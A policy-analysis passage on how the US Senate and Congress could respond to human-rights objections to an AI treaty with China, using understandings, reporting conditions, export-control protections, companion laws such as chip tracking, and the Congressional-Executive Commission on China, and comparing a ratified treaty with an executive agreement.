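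An AI treaty would fail in the Senate now, mostly for reasons unrelated to Chinese repression. The objection could matter in a closer vote. If a serious AI accident had won over most of the Senate, but the ten senators who signed the religious-freedom letter refused to support a text that was silent on surveillance, supporters would need 67 of the remaining 90 votes, or about 74%. Seven of the ten are Republicans, and Republican votes would be the hardest to get. Nothing suggests that the ten would take this position, but offering them something on human rights would be sensible.

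Public opinion might also sway senators. A poll that asked Americans whether they favour an AI agreement with China would not show whether omitting surveillance reduces support, because most respondents would not know what the text left out. A pollster would have to describe the same agreement to two random groups and tell only one of them that it does not limit police use of AI in Xinjiang. If about 60% of the first group were in favour, detecting a five-point drop in the second would take roughly 1,500 people in each. A third group could also be told that the Senate had attached a statement condemning the surveillance, to test whether this remedy, the easiest one, wins back support. None of the lawmakers whose statements are described here cites evidence of this kind, so a senator's claim that voters would punish a silent treaty, or would not care, is a guess.

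### What the Senate could attach to a treaty

Senators could respond to most of the objection without Beijing's agreement. The simplest way is to attach understandings of the text and declarations of their own position to the resolution in which they consent to the treaty.

The Senate could address the definition claim with an understanding, a formal interpretation included in its resolution approving the treaty. The understanding might state that "safe" and "safety" in the treaty refer only to the risks the treaty lists, and do not describe any government's use of AI for policing, censorship or surveillance. If China later told a standards body that an international treaty had settled the meaning of AI safety, American diplomats could cite the understanding in response. Officials in third countries are more likely to read the treaty than the Senate's resolution, so it would be better to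 put the same sentence in the treaty if China would accept it.

The Senate could declare that its consent does not endorse China's political system or its treatment of Uyghurs. This would answer the recognition claim only a little, because the ceremony, the photographs and China's seat on any governing body would still confer standing. Beijing would probably issue its own declaration about interference in its internal affairs. The record would then contain both positions, as it did after the 2024 Geneva talks, but this time the United States could name Xinjiang.

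The Senate can also set conditions that bind the president at home. It could require a yearly report on how Chinese police and censors use AI, with a list of any sanctions or export controls the administration considered and then postponed. This would be the most useful addition to the resolution because it would answer the displacement claim by requiring officials to put in writing any decision to shelve a sanction for the sake of the treaty. The 1988 amendment on human rights only urged the president to raise the subject, so it gave senators no way to check whether he did.

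### Protecting sanctions and export controls

Congress could keep sanctioning Chinese officials after ratification, because under American law a later statute overrides an earlier treaty inside the United States. But a statute that contradicted the treaty would still put the United States in breach of an international obligation. If the treaty opened chip sales between members, as MIRI's draft would by default, and Congress then banned sales to Chinese police, China could cite the breach as grounds for leaving.

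A treaty clause preserving each side's right to impose sanctions and control exports would remove this risk, but China would have to agree to it. An understanding to the same effect would not need China's signature, but it would have less force and could not cancel a plain promise to sell chips. Negotiators should therefore either not promise to sell chips or exclude police and security agencies from the promise.

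Such a clause answers the assistance claim and the legal part of the displacement claim, but it cannot ensure that the government will use the power it protects. Members of both parties have complained that customs officers are detaining fewer goods under the forced-labour law, even though no agreement with China limits that law.

### Companion laws

Congress could pass other laws before or alongside a treaty, and some bills that might be suitable are already well advanced. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes two that Senate leaders agreed to include in the annual defence bill, which was stuck until after the elections. Cotton's bill would require advanced chips to carry a location-tracking mechanism and exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0. The second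 Senate bill, led by the Republican Pete Ricketts with Schumer and others, would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to manufacturers in adversary nations.

Supporters of both bills want to preserve the American lead, and neither bill is aimed at surveillance. But Cotton's would make it easier to keep chips from the police in Xinjiang. A buyer in Shanghai could easily evade a rule against sales to the region by shipping the chips west. With location tracking, the exporter could find out that they had moved. Congress would then need only a short addition that treats an advanced chip's arrival in Xinjiang as a diversion.

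These laws would leave much of the surveillance untouched, since cameras and databases do not need the most advanced chips. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep Cotton's bill out of the defence bill, and the Dutch government objected to Ricketts's bill on behalf of the equipment maker ASML. Beijing said that these and similar measures would disrupt the world's chip supply. If the administration wanted an AI treaty badly enough, it might offer to drop the bills, which would be harder if Congress had passed them before negotiations began.

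A proposal from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would help answer the definition claim. On 7 October 2026 she published a six-point framework that includes coordinated export controls and an emergency channel with Beijing modelled on the Cold War hotline (IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*). It would also let people challenge important automated decisions about jobs, health care or credit and have a qualified person review them. Defendants in Shanghai have no such protection when software rates how dangerous they are. An American law would not protect them, but with such a law Americans would still see preventing abuse by powerful institutions as part of what AI rules are for, whatever a treaty with China covered.

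Merkley's legislation against transnational repression would do more for some of the people directly affected, because it would strengthen the American response when foreign governments stalk, threaten or assault their critics abroad. It would help Uyghurs in Virginia, though not those in Xinjiang, and Washington could enforce it without Beijing's cooperation. A majority leader who wanted votes for an AI treaty could promise to bring the bill to the floor before the treaty.

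### The Commission that Congress created in 2000

Congress has already had to consider how to monitor human rights in China after giving up a source of pressure. Under the Jackson-Vanik amendment, the president had to renew China's normal tariff treatment every year, and Congress could vote to overturn the renewal. This gave members an annual occasion to debate Chinese repression. By the mid-1990s, the threat to end normal tariff treatment had weakened. Congress never ended the treatment, and in 1994 President Bill Clinton renewed it even though China had not made the human rights progress he had set as a condition.

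In 2000, as China prepared to join the World Trade Organization, President Clinton asked Congress to make normal trade relations with China permanent. The House agreed by 237 to 197 and the Senate by 83 to 15. The same law created the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. Two House members, the Democrat Sander Levin and the Republican Doug Bereuter, had proposed the Commission partly to reassure colleagues who were reluctant to give up the yearly review of China's trade status. The Commission, which includes senators, representatives and executive branch officials, holds hearings, keeps a database of political prisoners and publishes an annual report on human rights and the rule of law in China.

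Critics can say that replacing the yearly review with the Commission was a poor exchange. The Commission has no power to impose anything, and sixteen years after Congress created it, the authorities in Xinjiang began to fill the camps. But the yearly review had not prevented much either, because Beijing had learned that Washington would not carry out the threat. The Commission has outlasted any single president's attention, and it gave members of both parties a staff, a body of evidence and a reason to work together. Marco Rubio, Jeff Merkley and Jim McGovern, the main sponsors of the forced-labour law of 2021, have all led it.

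Levin and Bereuter got their Commission while the administration still needed votes. Senators who wanted something similar for AI would have to ask for it before approving a treaty, because the administration would no longer need their votes afterward.

Congress could instruct the existing Commission to publish a yearly report on AI in Chinese policing and censorship, and fund the staff to do it. The Liccardo–Kiley bill already requires the State and Commerce departments to update Congress on the negotiations every month. If the Commission also received those updates, its staff could compare the progress of the talks with the dates of sanctions, import detentions and public statements. Testing the displacement claim requires this comparison, and nobody is currently obliged to collect the evidence for it.

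The next table sets the devices against the four claims.

| Device | Recognition | Definition | Displacement | Assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding on the meaning of "safety" | No | Partly | No | No |
| Declaration on surveillance | Slightly | Slightly | No | No |
| Yearly report on postponed measures | No | No | Yes, if officials are honest | No |
| Protection for sanctions and export controls | No | No | In law | Largely |
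| Chip-tracking law with a rule on Xinjiang | No | No | Partly | For advanced chips |
| American law on automated decisions | No | Partly | No | No |
| Commission reporting on AI | Slightly | Partly | Yes, by exposing it | No |

All the devices meet Banks's test, because each would be worth having even if China broke the treaty. But they do not address recognition, since nothing Congress passes can take back the standing China gains by being a partner.

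### An agreement without a vote

A president who could not get 67 votes might choose an executive agreement. Trump would be especially likely to, since none of the AI understandings he reached with Xi in 2026 needed a vote. The Senate would then pass no resolution of consent to carry the understanding, the declaration and the conditions, and senators who disliked the silence on surveillance would have no formal occasion to say so.

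An executive agreement is also easier to undo than a treaty. Barack Obama concluded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without submitting it as a treaty, and Donald Trump abandoned it in 2018. China's leaders would have to assume that the next president might break the current one's promise, which would make them less willing to give up anything important in return. A hotline could work despite that uncertainty, but a decades-long halt to training large models could not.

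Senate approval would make an agreement only somewhat harder for a later president to abandon, though. A treaty usually requires notice before withdrawal and is politically harder to leave, but presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Trump withdrew it from the INF Treaty in 2019.

As a middle way, Congress could authorize an agreement by ordinary law, although in practice most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. The Liccardo–Kiley bill directs officials to negotiate an agreement, and it could become such a law if Congress added authority to conclude it. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. That would be a good time for members who care about surveillance to add a duty to report to the Commission and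 a ban on sharing methods with the Chinese police. If they wait until the agreement is finished, the law may already have approved it.
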